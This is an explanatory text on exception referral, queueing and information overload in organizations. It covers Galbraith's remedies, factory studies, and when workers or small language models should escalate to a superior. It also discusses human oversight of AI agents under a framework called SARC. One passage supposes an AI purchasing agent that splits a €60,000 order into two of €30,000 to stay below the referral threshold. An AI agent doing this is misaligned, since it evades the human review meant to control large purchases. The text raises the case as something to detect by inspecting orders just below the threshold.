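If managers behave this way, overload is worse than the queueing formula implies, because the formula uses a fixed rate of 16 cases settled a day, however busy the manager is. If 18 cases arrive each day, the backlog grows by two a day at that rate, but by four if the pressure cuts the manager's output to 14.

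The evidence that more information harms performance is mixed. Rudd and Rudd's review includes some management studies in which it did and others in which it helped. In most studies of consumers and clinical psychologists, who could take as long as they liked, more information either improved judgement or made no difference. Rudd and Rudd also object that many of the experiments forced people to take in everything at a set pace, whereas people normally choose what to attend to. A manager can leave a referral unopened but usually cannot control how many arrive, so neither the self-paced nor the forced-pace studies match a manager's situation exactly.

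### What a worker does without an answer

The kind of damage overload does depends on the default rule workers follow when no answer arrives. Under delegation by default, they carry on, which protects the schedule but harms the product. An organization can instead tell them to keep waiting or to drop the action.

Waiting keeps faults out of the work but leaves people idle. It also limits the queue. If ten workers each stop work until their case is answered, the manager can never have more than ten cases, and new exceptions become rarer because fewer people are working. The overload then shows up as low output, and the manager may blame the workers for it.

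*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, denies an action referred to a human operator if no operator can answer in time. AI agents are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions such as placing orders. When an action requires referral, the program holds it until an operator approves, changes or denies it. The time limit for each referral is based on how long someone could still undo the action without mounting costs. In Besanson's example, a purchasing agent must refer any order of €50,000 or more, and the program denies the order if 600 seconds pass without a decision.

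Besanson argues that if silence counted as permission, human oversight would vanish whenever operators were overloaded. The European Union's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, and Besanson treats effectiveness as a measurable property of the queue, which depends on how many operators there are and how many actions trigger a referral.

Besanson regards referral as too slow when the expected wait exceeds the time limit, but many cases can exceed the limit even when the average is within it. In the single-manager model, if the average time to an answer equals the limit, 37% of cases exceed it. To reduce that to 5%, the average must be about a third of the limit.

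In SARC's algorithm, an agent can plan something else if an operator denies its request, but a timeout ends the agent's whole run. An overloaded operator can therefore stop more work than a strict one who answers promptly.

The best default depends on what happens if the worker is wrong. Suppose operators would stop one large order in twenty, and each bad order would lose €50,000. Letting an unanswered order through costs €2,500 on average, so refusing it is cheaper only if losing a good order costs less than about €2,600. In other work, doing nothing may cause serious harm, as when a nurse cannot reach a doctor about a patient's falling blood pressure. Delegation by default makes most sense when faults are easy to repair later and someone keeps a list of them.

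The default also affects whether people ask. A worker who wants to go ahead has a reason to ask when the manager is busiest if silence means permission, and a reason not to ask at all if it means refusal.

### Signs a manager can measure

The simulation's outputs suggest several measures that a manager can take from ordinary records. Each can look healthy while the channel is overloaded.

| Sign | How to measure it | Why it can mislead |
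|---|---|---|
| Backlog | Referrals waiting at the end of each day | Hasty approvals and withdrawn cases shrink it |
| Time to an answer | Time from referral to a usable reply | The average leaves out cases that never get a reply |
| Unanswered share | Referrals with no reply by the worker's deadline, divided by all referrals | It misses exceptions that nobody referred |
| Missed communication | Unanswered requests and missed meetings, divided by the total | Some requests and meetings don't deserve attention |
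| Time lost to waiting | Hours that workers spend waiting for decisions | Workers may fill the time with less useful tasks |
| Rework | Hours of repeated work, divided by all hours | It falls when workers ignore failures |

The backlog also gives a quick estimate of the wait. If 24 referrals are waiting and the manager settles 16 a day in order of arrival, a new case will take about a day and a half. As with the exception rate, several weeks of records are more useful than a single count. Recording the age of the oldest cases also helps, because a manager who picks by priority can have a short average wait while a few cases wait for weeks.

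Changes in the amount of rework are easy to misread. A fall may mean that the work has improved or that engineers are ignoring failures. A rise may be a good sign, because designers often repeat a task to find a better design, as Chachere and colleagues point out. The simulation does not distinguish this kind of repetition from waste.

### When the number of referrals falls

The simulation counts every failed check, including those that engineers go on to ignore, but a real manager sees only the cases that workers choose to refer. A worker who waited two days for the last answer may not ask the next question, which shortens the queue for everyone else. The channel can settle into a state where the wait is bearable only because some workers have stopped asking.

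Suppose the invented team has 16 exceptions a day, which equals the manager's capacity, but workers do not refer four of them. The manager receives 12, utilisation is 0.75, and answers take an hour on average. The queue figures look healthy, but a quarter of the exceptions never reach the manager. If the manager now increases the time set aside from four hours a day to five, capacity rises to 20. Workers notice that answers come faster and refer 15 cases a day, which brings utilisation back to 0.75. The manager may think the extra hour created three new problems a day, but workers already had those problems and were not referring them.

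This example comes from the queue model rather than field data, and referrals can fall for better reasons. A new rule may cover cases that people used to refer, or colleagues may settle them, as the Team-X engineers did. A fall is probably an improvement if it follows a new rule and affects only the cases that rule covers, but probably not if it follows a month of slow answers and affects all kinds of case.

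AI agents can produce the same ambiguity without becoming discouraged. Besanson recommends agents that anticipate which actions will trigger a referral and plan around them, because this reduces the load on operators. But referrals would also fall if a purchasing agent split a €60,000 order into two of €30,000 to stay below the referral threshold. A count of referrals would not distinguish the two, so someone would have to examine the orders just below the threshold.

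The most direct check is to inspect finished work, whether or not anyone referred it. Suppose a team's referrals fall from 18% of tasks to 10%, and the manager examines 100 finished tasks at random. If eight contain an exception that the worker should have referred but didn't, exceptions probably still arise in about 18% of tasks. With a sample this small, the share of tasks with unreferred exceptions could plausibly be between 4% and 15%, but even 4% would mean that referrals fell partly because workers stopped referring some exceptions.

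## Reducing exceptions or adding capacity

Galbraith describes four remedies for an overloaded channel. Slack and self-contained units reduce the number of exceptions, while information systems and direct dealings between departments add capacity to settle them. Kamal notes in his review of the 1977 book that an organization can combine these remedies, and Galbraith expects the choice to depend on what each would cost.

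### Slack

An organization creates slack by making its targets easier to meet. It can promise a later delivery date, allow a bigger budget or keep more stock between departments. Workers then miss fewer targets, so they refer fewer exceptions. Slack also keeps a problem in one department from spreading to the next. If assembly holds three days' worth of machined parts, a machine can stop for two days without anyone rescheduling assembly.

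In an invented example, a workshop takes 10 days on average to finish a job, and the times follow a normal distribution. The share of jobs finished late depends on how many days the workshop promises and on the standard deviation, which measures how unpredictable the times are.

| Promised time | Late jobs, standard deviation 2 days | Late jobs, standard deviation 4 days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 15.9% | 30.9% |
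| 13 days | 6.7% | 22.7% |
| 14 days | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 16 days | 0.1% | 6.7% |

Suppose the workshop finishes 100 jobs a week and its manager can deal with 10 late ones. If the standard deviation is 2 days, promising jobs in 12 days makes about 16 late, which overloads the manager, while promising 13 days makes about 7 late. If the standard deviation doubles to 4 days, the workshop must promise 14 days to keep late jobs to 16, and 16 days to keep them to 7. The share of late jobs depends only on how many standard deviations of slack the promise includes, so the slack above the average time must also double, from three days to six in the 7-job case. This illustrates Galbraith's claim that slack must grow with uncertainty. Real job times often include a few very long delays, and a normal distribution then understates the slack needed to make late jobs very rare.

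Slack can also create exceptions. Tenhiälä (2009), in *Contingency Theories of Order Management, Capacity Planning, and Exception Processing*, points out that the longer work takes to get through a factory, the more time there is for something to go wrong. Suppose 1% of customers change their order for each day of promised time. With a standard deviation of 4 days, a 12-day promise then produces about 43 exceptions per 100 jobs, counting both late jobs and changed orders. As the promise lengthens, the total falls to about 20 at 18 or 19 days, then rises. A manager who can settle only 10 exceptions a week would need another remedy as well.

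The burden of slack depends on who has to wait and what their time is worth. Galbraith describes a rural clinic that made no advance schedule. A doctor examined each patient and sent them on to whichever specialists they needed, and the queues outside the specialists' doors kept every doctor busy. Patients put up with the waiting because they treated the visit almost as a holiday and hotels were cheap. The city clinic that later paid for continuous scheduling could not rely on queues, because its patients had other things to do. Another clinic tried to reduce uncertainty by sending new patients a detailed questionnaire about their symptoms, so that it could book the right specialists before they arrived.

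Customers may also accept slack because they have no alternative. In his 1974 article, Galbraith observes that job shops quote delivery times long enough to keep their scheduling manageable. Since they all have the same problem, a standard delivery time develops across the industry. Boeing could no longer quote such long delivery times after 1964, when each delay meant selling fewer aircraft.

### What happens if nobody chooses

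Galbraith argues in the same article that an organization that adopts none of the remedies gets slack anyway. Its work runs late or over budget until it can handle the remaining demands. In the workshop example, suppose the standard deviation doubles but the workshop keeps promising 12 days. About 31 jobs a week are late, the manager deals with 10, and the other 21 customers wait. These customers get the longer delivery time the workshop could have promised, but they find out too late to plan for it.

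As a prediction, this is hard to refute, because any late, expensive or poor work counts as slack. It is more useful as a warning that unplanned slack harms performance. *Association Between Supply Chain Glitches and Operating Performance* compares firms that announced a supply-chain problem with firms of similar size in similar industries. In the year before the announcement, the affected firms averaged 6.92% lower sales growth, 10.66% higher growth in costs and 13.88% higher growth in inventories, and they did not recover quickly. These figures probably overstate the harm from ordinary overload, because a problem that a firm announces is likely to be serious. It may also have nothing to do with a congested hierarchy.

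### Self-contained units

An organization can group people by product, region or type of customer and give each group most of the specialists it needs. General Motors was an early example, with separate divisions for Chevrolet, Pontiac, Cadillac and other lines. *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure and Its Use in Predicting Effects* (Malone, 1986) describes the pure form of this structure, in which each division has its own engineering, manufacturing and marketing departments. The head of Chevrolet can therefore send a new design to Chevrolet's engineers without asking the central office. If a factory that makes only Chevrolets breaks down, the other divisions can carry on.

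Organizing a firm by product instead of by function means fewer exceptions reach the general manager. The head of a product division oversees both design and assembly, so a clash between them goes to the division head instead of the general manager. Some clashes no longer occur, because the products don't compete for the same people.

The drawback is duplication or a loss of specialist skill. Galbraith's 1974 article gives the example of three client groups that each need about a third of a computer programmer. Suppose each group has enough work to keep a programmer busy 30% of the time, and each job takes a day on average. One shared programmer would be busy 90% of the time. By the queueing formula, a job would take ten days on average from request to completion, and the groups would argue about whose job should be done first. If each group had its own programmer, a job would take 1.4 days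 and the groups would have no reason to argue, but the organization would employ three programmers who were each idle 70% of the time. If the groups' other professionals did the programming themselves and took twice as long, the work would take up 1.8 people's time instead of 0.9.

Technical quality may also decline. Galbraith cites a study by Donald Marquis and David Straight, who found that research and development projects organized by function performed better technically than those with dedicated staff.

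Factories can apply the same idea on a smaller scale. A manufacturing cell groups all the machines a family of products needs, often in a U-shaped layout so that one operator can run several of them. According to Tenhiälä, parts that used to move back and forth between departments can then move through the cell in one direction. This makes disruptions easier to contain, but some factories cannot afford the extra machines.

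Self-containment is therefore most attractive when each product has enough work to keep its own specialists and equipment busy. It is usually partial, and firms often keep legal services or finance in a central department. The general manager still has to settle conflicts over whatever the divisions share.

Boeing could have reorganized the 747 around the tail, wing and body sections, which would have split one large scheduling problem into several smaller ones. Instead, it kept its functional departments and paid for a more detailed scheduling system. Galbraith reports that the gains from specialization and fuller use of labour were judged to be worth more than the cost of the system.

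### Vertical information systems

A firm that keeps its targets and its departments can instead pay to collect and process more information. Galbraith classifies information systems by how much of the organization they cover and how often they are updated. A factory might record the state of every job once a fortnight and compute a schedule for all departments using linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within a set of limits. The schedule goes out of date as machines break down and people fall ill. American Airlines' SABRE reservation system avoided this by recording each booking as it was made, so every decision about a seat used current information from the whole network.

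The cost comes from the clerks, computers and planners. Galbraith's 1974 article suggests reducing it with a formal language such as accounting, which conveys a lot in few symbols. The remedy therefore suits information that people can put into numbers or standard categories. A computer can easily report that a delivery is three days late, but less easily why two departments disagree about what a customer wants. In such cases, Galbraith thinks it may be easier to move the decision down to the people who have the information.

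#### Repairing a plan or replacing it

An exception to a plan usually leads to a repair, such as moving one job to a later date. Galbraith argues that once there are enough exceptions, making a new plan is better than continuing to repair the old one. He doesn't say how many exceptions are enough, but we can derive a simple rule.

Suppose making a new schedule takes 20 hours of planners' time and each repair takes half an hour. Forty repairs then take as long as a new schedule. If a new plan takes time F and a repair takes time c, the rule is to replan after F/c repairs.

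This rule gives the lowest cost if exceptions become steadily more common as the plan ages. Let a plan that is t days old produce a × t exceptions a day, where a measures how fast it goes out of date. If the organization replans every T days, each plan needs aT²/2 repairs, and the average cost per day is:

F/T + caT/2

The first term is the work spent on planning, which falls as T grows, and the second is the work spent on repairs, which rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best time to replan is when repairs have taken as much work as a new plan would.

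With these figures and a = 1, the best interval is about nine days, and planning and repairs together take 4.5 hours a day. If the schedule goes out of date four times as fast, the best interval falls to 4.5 days and the total doubles to 9 hours a day. Software that cut the time needed to make a new schedule from 20 hours to 5 would bring the total back to 4.5 hours a day, with a new schedule every 2.2 days. A better information system can therefore be worth its price when work becomes less predictable.

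The rule fails if exceptions don't depend on the plan's age. If customers change their orders at the same rate under any schedule, a new schedule saves no repairs. A manager should therefore check whether exceptions become more common towards the end of each plan before replanning more often. F should also include the trouble a new schedule causes people who have arranged their work around the old one.

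#### When more data makes the overload worse

More information can overload the person who has to use it. The manager in the earlier example has four hours a day for exceptions and needs 15 minutes for each, which allows 16 a day. If a new system sends this manager 60 status reports a day, and each takes two minutes to read, only two hours are left for exceptions and capacity falls to 8 a day.

The reports may also help the manager settle cases faster. But even if the time per case falls from 15 minutes to 12, two hours are enough for only 10 cases. To still settle 16 cases a day, the manager must spend no more than 48 minutes on the reports, which is enough time to read 24 of them. Taylor's advice to send managers condensed reports applies here. So does Galbraith's suggestion that a firm that collects more data may also have to pay for assistants or computers to help the decision-maker use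 it.

### Lateral relations

The remaining remedy is to let people in different departments settle a case together without referring it to their common superior. Galbraith calls such arrangements lateral relations, and in his 1974 article he lists them in the order he expects organizations to adopt them as uncertainty grows. The examples in the table concern a manufacturer with a part that is hard to make.

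| Arrangement | Example | When it is no longer enough |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | The foreman calls the designer and they agree on a change | The two departments have too many questions for each other |
| Liaison role | A design engineer works in the factory and handles these questions | Problems involve seven or eight departments |
| Task force | Each affected department sends someone to a group that meets until it has solved the problem | Similar problems keep returning |
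| Team | The group becomes permanent | Its members disagree and there is no obvious leader |
| Integrating role | A product manager, who has no authority over the departments, helps them agree | The work is too uncertain for expertise and persuasion to settle disputes |
| Managerial linking role | The product manager gains power over the departments' budgets | Control of the budget does not give enough influence |
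| Matrix | Some staff report to both a department head and a product manager | This is Galbraith's last step |

These arrangements often take more working time than a referral, but the time comes from people who are less busy. If the foreman and the designer talk for 20 minutes each, the firm uses 40 minutes where the manager would have needed 15. This can still be worthwhile because it reduces delays for the exceptions that still go to the manager. If a manager receives 14.4 exceptions a day and workers start to settle a quarter of them directly, the manager's utilisation falls from 0.9 to 0.675, and the average time to get the manager's answer falls from 150 minutes to 46.

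Groups take much more staff time. If eight department heads spend an hour on a case, they use a full working day between them. Such meetings make sense for cases that affect most of the departments and would take the general manager a long time to understand, but they waste time on a problem between two machines.

Direct contact also loses the wider view that a superior would bring. The foreman and the designer may agree on a change that suits them both but causes trouble in testing, which neither of them sees. A task force deals with this by including every affected department, if whoever sets it up knows which departments those are.

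The later steps add managers, like the integrators in Lawrence and Lorsch's plastics firm, and create new disputes about authority. According to Kamal, Galbraith discusses in his 1977 book how lateral relations blur authority and responsibility, and proposes charting responsibilities to clarify them. The problem is especially serious in a matrix. If a department head and a product manager give the same engineer conflicting instructions and can't agree, the conflict goes to their common superior, whose load the matrix was meant to reduce.

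Lateral relations are most useful when a firm needs to keep its specialists together in functional departments but the information for its decisions is too ambiguous to put into a report.

### Evidence from projects and factories

Galbraith and Marquis tested several of the remedies together in a study of 32 R&D projects for NASA and the US Department of Defense. They used a regression to see which features were associated with cost and schedule overruns, and Galbraith reported the results while the study was still in progress. One feature was whether the project used PERT, a method of scheduling linked activities that gives managers a detailed view of progress. Another was whether its professionals worked for a project manager, which makes the project more self-contained, or for functional departments. They also recorded whether the contractor had faced competitive bidding, on the assumption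 that a contractor without competitors could put more slack into its estimates.

Functional projects that subcontracted a lot and did not use PERT were the most likely to overrun, as Galbraith had predicted. But projects with their own staff did best under the same conditions, and he could find no obvious explanation.

The statistical evidence is also weak. A t-value is an estimate divided by its standard error. With nine coefficients estimated from only 32 projects, a t-value must reach about 2.07 to meet the usual 5% standard. The unexplained result had a t-value of 2.50, while the predicted one was just short, at 2.04. The t-value for competitive bidding was only 1.02, so the study provides very little evidence about slack.

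*Integrated Manufacturing*, published later in MIT Sloan Management Review, identifies two dominant strategies among manufacturers, which roughly match Galbraith's distinction between reducing exceptions and adding capacity. Just-in-time production, which Toyota developed, simplifies the work and removes waste. Computer-integrated manufacturing connects machines and departments through information systems.

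*Information-processing alternatives for coping with manufacturing environment complexity* (1999) compares Galbraith's remedies in 164 plants. The complexity of a plant's environment was related to all five measures of manufacturing performance. Self-contained tasks and lateral relations changed this relationship for at least some of the measures, but investment in information systems did not. Multifunctional employees, simple product designs and just-in-time practices were among the most effective ways of coping with complexity.

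Just-in-time practices helped even though factories that use them keep little stock, which is hard to reconcile with the view that slack is the natural response to complexity. These factories can cope with little stock if they have removed enough of the causes of exceptions. Some of the other effective practices, such as long-running purchase orders and close relationships with customers, also reduce surprises from outside. Galbraith's 1977 book treats reducing outside surprises as a separate approach, in which the organization tries to change its environment, for example by cooperating with other firms.

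Tenhiälä found that information systems helped with only one kind of problem. He surveyed 163 processes for making machinery and asked how often plans changed because of suppliers, internal problems or customers. He also asked whether people communicated these changes by email or telephone, in review meetings between departments, or through the company's planning software. The planning software supports central decisions and so resembles Galbraith's vertical information systems, while the meetings are a form of lateral relations.

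The figures below show how the link between each kind of problem and delivery performance changed with greater use of a channel. A positive figure means the problem appeared to do less harm where people used the channel more.

| Source of the problem | Email | Review meetings | Planning software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Internal operations | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Customers | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

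Only the software's figure for suppliers and the two larger figures for meetings were statistically significant. Tenhiälä had predicted this pattern. When a supplier fails to deliver, everyone can see that the material is missing, and a planner with a view of the whole schedule can quickly bring another job forward. When a customer asks for a change, sales, engineering and production may have to work out together what is possible and what it would cost. This contrast resembles Daft and Lengel's distinction between uncertainty, which more data can reduce, and equivocality, which people have to talk through.

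The exact size of the effects is doubtful. Each extra point on the scale of supplier problems went with a delivery score 0.52 points lower at factories whose use of the software was one standard deviation below average, but 0.18 points higher at those one standard deviation above. Taken literally, the second figure means that unreliable suppliers improved deliveries at factories that used the software more than average. The survey also measured everything at one time, so well-run factories may simply have had both better deliveries and better procedures.

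The two factory studies may disagree about information systems because they measured different things. The 1999 study measured investment in systems, whereas Tenhiälä asked whether people used the software to communicate particular changes. A system that helps only with supplier problems could easily show no effect in a study that combines all kinds of complexity. Neither study measured the managers' workload, so the remedies may have worked without reducing it.

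The evidence on informal contact is also mixed. Email made no difference in Tenhiälä's survey, and he reports that using the telephone data would not have changed the results. In Team-X, side conversations seem to have removed a bottleneck that the simulation predicted. Informal contact may work better when everyone affected is in the same room, or when a formal procedure already exists. Tenhiälä and Fabrizio Salvador proposed the second condition in *Looking Inside Glitch Mitigation Capability* (2014), arguing that formal channels do more to protect deliveries when people supplement them with informal ones.

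## Deciding which problems are worth referring

Whichever remedies an organization adopts, some exceptions remain, and workers must decide which to refer. Referring an exception is worthwhile if the expected loss from deciding it wrongly is greater than the burden of asking.

Suppose a clerk is deciding on an unusual refund. A wrong decision would cost the firm €200, and asking the manager would take €30 of working time. A clerk who is 90% sure of the answer faces an expected loss of 10% × €200 = €20 and should decide alone. A clerk who is 80% sure faces an expected loss of €40 and should ask. The break-even confidence is 1 − 30/200 = 85%. In general, this threshold is 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error). DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold costs less on average, as long as the worker's confidence is accurate and the answer from above is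 always right.

Managers can also be wrong. If the manager is right 95% of the time, asking still leaves an expected loss of 5% × €200 = €10, so the threshold for deciding alone falls to 80%. Workers can also misjudge their own chances of being right. A clerk who overestimates them by 10 points decides alone whenever the true chance is above 70%, even though asking would be cheaper up to 80%.

### A threshold for work in progress

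People often start a task and only later find that it is too hard for them. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when to refer in such a case. A small, cheap language model (the junior) writes an answer in a fixed number of steps. At any step it can hand the task to a larger and more expensive model (the senior). Shaikh's rule is to hand over when the junior's confidence is below

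q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

- q is the probability that the senior's answer is right.
- γ is the cost of handing over, including the senior's computing and the delay.
- L is the cost of a wrong final answer.
- T is the number of steps in the junior's answer, and t is the number it has taken, so T − t steps are left.
- κ is the cost of each further step by the junior.

The rule compares the expected losses from two choices. Handing over now loses γ, plus an expected (1 − q)L in case the senior is wrong. Finishing alone loses (T − t)κ for the remaining steps, plus an expected (1 − B)L in case the junior is wrong, where B is the junior's confidence. Handing over has the lower expected loss when B is below the threshold q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L. The first part, q − γ/L, is the clerk's rule with a fallible manager. The last term raises the threshold when handing over would save a lot of work.

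For example, let q = 0.95, L = 100, γ = 10 and κ = 1, with five steps left. The threshold is 0.95 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.90. If congestion raises γ to 40, the threshold falls to 0.60. A junior with a confidence of 0.75 should therefore hand over when the senior is free, since the expected loss is 15, compared with 30 for finishing alone. When the senior is congested, handing over raises the expected loss to 45, so the junior should finish alone. Shaikh includes delay in γ but keeps γ fixed. We extend this by letting γ rise with the queue.

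The method is Bayesian because a program updates the junior's confidence at every step. It uses signals such as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The program learns from past answers how common each signal is in right and wrong answers. A confidence of 60% means odds of success of 1.5 to 1. A signal that is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones halves these odds to 0.75 to 1, or a confidence of 43%.

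### Tests of the threshold

The formula leaves out a third choice, taking one more step before deciding. Shaikh measured how much this omission matters in a simulation of 40,000 tasks with 40 steps each. The junior was right 60% of the time and the senior 90%. The penalties were 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for handing over a task and 0.002 for each step the junior took. The formula's threshold at the first step was 0.83, above the junior's starting confidence of 0.60, so the junior handed over 62% of the tasks immediately.

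A better policy works backwards from the last step. At each step, it compares the loss from handing over now with the loss from taking one more step plus the expected loss after that if it chooses well. In the simulation, its threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it rose to 0.75.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Right answers | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
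| Junior alone | 0% | 60.1% | 0.080 |
| Senior alone | 100% | 90.1% | 0.150 |
| Formula | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Working backwards | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 |

Two of the policies beat the senior only because the simulated senior has the same chance of success on every task, however hard. Shaikh warns against giving this any weight. The comparison between the policies is more informative. The formula gives the right threshold at the last step, when no more evidence is coming, so it suits a worker who has already learned what they can about a case. A worker who would learn a lot from ten more minutes on a case should usually spend them before deciding whether to refer it.

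Shaikh also tried the idea on 257 programming tasks with two real models, using the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder as the junior and the 7-billion-parameter version as the senior. The junior alone solved 62.3% of the tasks and the senior 80.9%. When the junior handed over as soon as its confidence fell below 0.5, the pair solved 74.7%. It handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. The two models together generated slightly fewer tokens than the junior alone, because the junior abandoned many failing answers early. Letting the junior finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over was about as accurate as handing over early, but used 41% more tokens than the junior alone.

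The saving is smaller in money than in tokens because a model more than four times the size costs more per token. Shaikh also chose a constant threshold by trying several values, so the experiment supports early referral in general but does not test the formula.

The results for individual tasks show that q is easy to overestimate. The senior solved 81% of all tasks but only 54 of the 97 that the junior failed, or 56%. It also failed about 4% of the tasks that the junior solved. Suppose these shares hold at every level of confidence, and consider tasks that the junior has a 20% chance of solving. With q = 0.81, the formula gives a gain of 61 points from referral. The real gain is about 44 points, because the senior solves only 56% of the 80% that the junior would fail, and fails a few of the rest. The hardest cases are therefore less worth referring than they seem, because the senior is likely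 to fail them too.

The junior's confidence was also a rough guide to whether its answer was right. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, confidence at the end of the answer was higher for the right one in 76% of pairs. Confidence at the start was higher for the right one in 51%, hardly better than chance. Shaikh proves that at the formula's threshold, errors in confidence raise the expected cost of the choice by at most L times the average error. If L is 100 and confidence is off by 5 percentage points on average, the extra cost is at most 5 per task.

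Answers that look right but are wrong do the most damage. When Shaikh gave 30% of the simulated failures the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%, although the junior would have got just as many wrong. Misplaced confidence is therefore another reason to check finished work when referrals become rarer.

### How much workers should know

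A worker's confidence depends on what they know, which an organization partly chooses when it trains them. The economist Luis Garicano modelled this choice in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) presents a simpler version of the model and tests it.

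In the model, workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to a solver, who can deal with all of them. If workers learned the rare problems instead, they would ask more questions for the same amount of training. Such a hierarchy makes sense when people cannot easily tell who has the answer. Otherwise, they go straight to the person who has it, as a householder with faulty wiring calls an electrician and as the Team-X engineers consulted one another.

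Workers should learn to solve a kind of problem if the help they would otherwise need costs more than the training. Suppose each worker meets one problem per period, and 5% of problems are of a certain kind. Each request for help takes a fifth of a period from a solver who costs €3,000 per period. Teaching a worker to handle these problems saves 0.05 × 0.2 × €3,000 = €30 per period, so it is worthwhile if acquiring and maintaining the knowledge costs less than that.

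If workers solve a share F of their problems and each request takes h periods of the solver's time, one solver can serve 1/(h(1 − F)) workers. With h = 0.2 and F = 0.8, one solver can serve 25 workers. If F falls to 0.6, each worker asks for help twice as often, so the solver can serve only 12.5. A modest loss of skill among the workers can therefore double the number of solvers a firm needs.

These figures are upper limits, because Garicano's model has no queue and a solver with 25 such workers is busy all the time. To keep utilisation at or below 0.75, each solver could have at most 18 workers.

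Technology can change both h and F. Better databases or design software make it easier for workers to find answers themselves, so they should solve more problems and each manager should be able to supervise more people. Easier communication lowers h, which makes training workers less worthwhile and leads them to ask for help more often. Suppose a new messaging system halves h from 0.2 to 0.1. If F stayed at 0.8, one solver could serve 50 workers, up from 25. If the firm cuts training and F falls to 0.6, the number returns to 25, and at F = 0.5 it is 20.

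#### Evidence from manufacturers

Bloom and colleagues tested these predictions with data on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. They also asked whether workers controlled the pace and allocation of their tasks, and how many people reported directly to the manager. The researchers matched the answers to records of each firm's technology.

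| Technology | Outcome | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise resource planning, which combines a firm's data on production, orders, stock and staff | Plant manager's autonomy | Higher | Higher |
| Computer-assisted design and manufacturing | Workers' autonomy | Higher | Higher |
| Computer-assisted design and manufacturing | People reporting to the plant manager | More | More |
| Intranets | Plant manager's autonomy | Lower | Lower |
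| Intranets | Workers' autonomy | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| Intranets | People reporting to the plant manager | Unclear | Fewer, but not statistically significant |

Resource-planning software was associated with about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy for the plant manager, and an intranet with about 0.19 less. The opposite signs help to rule out some other explanations. For example, if both technologies mainly made it easier for plants to coordinate, both should have increased autonomy. Controlling for managers' bonuses made little difference.

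But firms choose their technology, so something else about them might explain both the technology and the autonomy. To deal with this, Bloom and colleagues used a firm's distance from Walldorf, Germany, where the leading resource-planning company, SAP, is based. Firms further away were less likely to have the software. They also used differences in telecommunications prices between countries, which have more effect on industries that rely heavily on intranets. The results had the expected signs, but the researchers concede that distance and prices predicted adoption less strongly than they had hoped. One estimate of the effect of resource-planning software was about ten times the ordinary estimate, which is hard to believe.

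The study supports fairly well the idea that how easy it is to ask affects who decides. It does not show how many questions anyone asked or how long they waited for answers, so it cannot show whether intranets overloaded headquarters.

### Why sensible referrals can flood a channel

A worker who refers a case considers their own wait but usually not the delay to everyone behind them. In an M/M/1 queue where λ cases arrive per hour and the manager can settle μ, each case takes 1/(μ − λ) hours on average, including the wait, so the workers together lose λ/(μ − λ) hours for every hour that passes.

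Adding one referral raises the workers' total by μ/(μ − λ)². This is the sum of the new case's own time, 1/(μ − λ), and the delay to others, λ/(μ − λ)². Dividing the delay by the case's own time gives λ/(μ − λ), which equals utilisation/(1 − utilisation). The table applies this ratio to the manager who takes 15 minutes per case.

| Utilisation | Time to the worker's own answer | Delay to others | Ratio |
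|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 |
| 0.75 | 60 minutes | 180 minutes | 3 |
| 0.9 | 150 minutes | 1,350 minutes | 9 |

At a utilisation of 0.9, a worker who waits two and a half hours for an answer also adds more than 22 hours to their colleagues' combined waiting time. Asking may still be the right choice from the worker's own point of view.

Suppose the team has 20 exceptions a day and the manager can settle 16. A wrong decision costs €300, the manager is always right, and each minute of waiting costs €0.50. The workers' confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If workers refer a case whenever the expected loss from deciding it themselves exceeds the cost of their own wait, they refer 14.5 cases a day. In the second column of figures, they must also pay €90 per referral, the cost of the delay to others when utilisation is 0.75.

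| | Workers count only their own wait | Workers also pay €90 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers refer when confidence is below | 73% | 60% |
| Referrals per day | 14.5 | 12 |
| Average time to an answer | 164 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Cost of waiting per day | €1,191 | €360 |
| Cost of wrong decisions per day | €224 | €480 |
| Total | €1,415 | €840 |

The charge more than doubles the cost of wrong decisions, but the team's total loss falls by about 40%. The totals exclude the charge because the money stays within the firm. No worker in the first case was careless or lazy, and no single worker could have shortened the queue much by referring fewer problems.

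Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, argued for correcting this kind of overuse with a toll. Yechiali (1971) extended the argument to queues with other patterns of arrivals in *On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process*. In Yechiali's model, the best rule for both an individual and the group is to join only if the queue is no longer than some limit. The two limits generally differ, and a toll can correct the difference.

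For example, suppose every answer is worth €95 and workers can see how many cases the manager has. Each 15 minutes of waiting costs €7.50, so a worker will join the queue with up to 11 cases ahead, at an expected cost of €90. If cases arise at 14.4 a day, the group does best when nobody joins with more than three ahead. A toll of €60 produces that limit by reducing the value of an answer to each worker to €35.

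A firm using tolls would have to change them with the load. At €0.50 a minute, the delay to others costs €15 per referral when utilisation is 0.5 and €675 when it is 0.9. A toll would also be unfair to departments with small budgets, and workers might hide expensive mistakes to avoid paying it. *Regulating an observable M/M/1 queue* (Haviv and Oz, 2015) reviews several ways to control a queue and proposes new ones that do not involve payments. Quotas and gatekeepers also limit referrals without charging for them.

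### Whether AI models respond to the cost of asking

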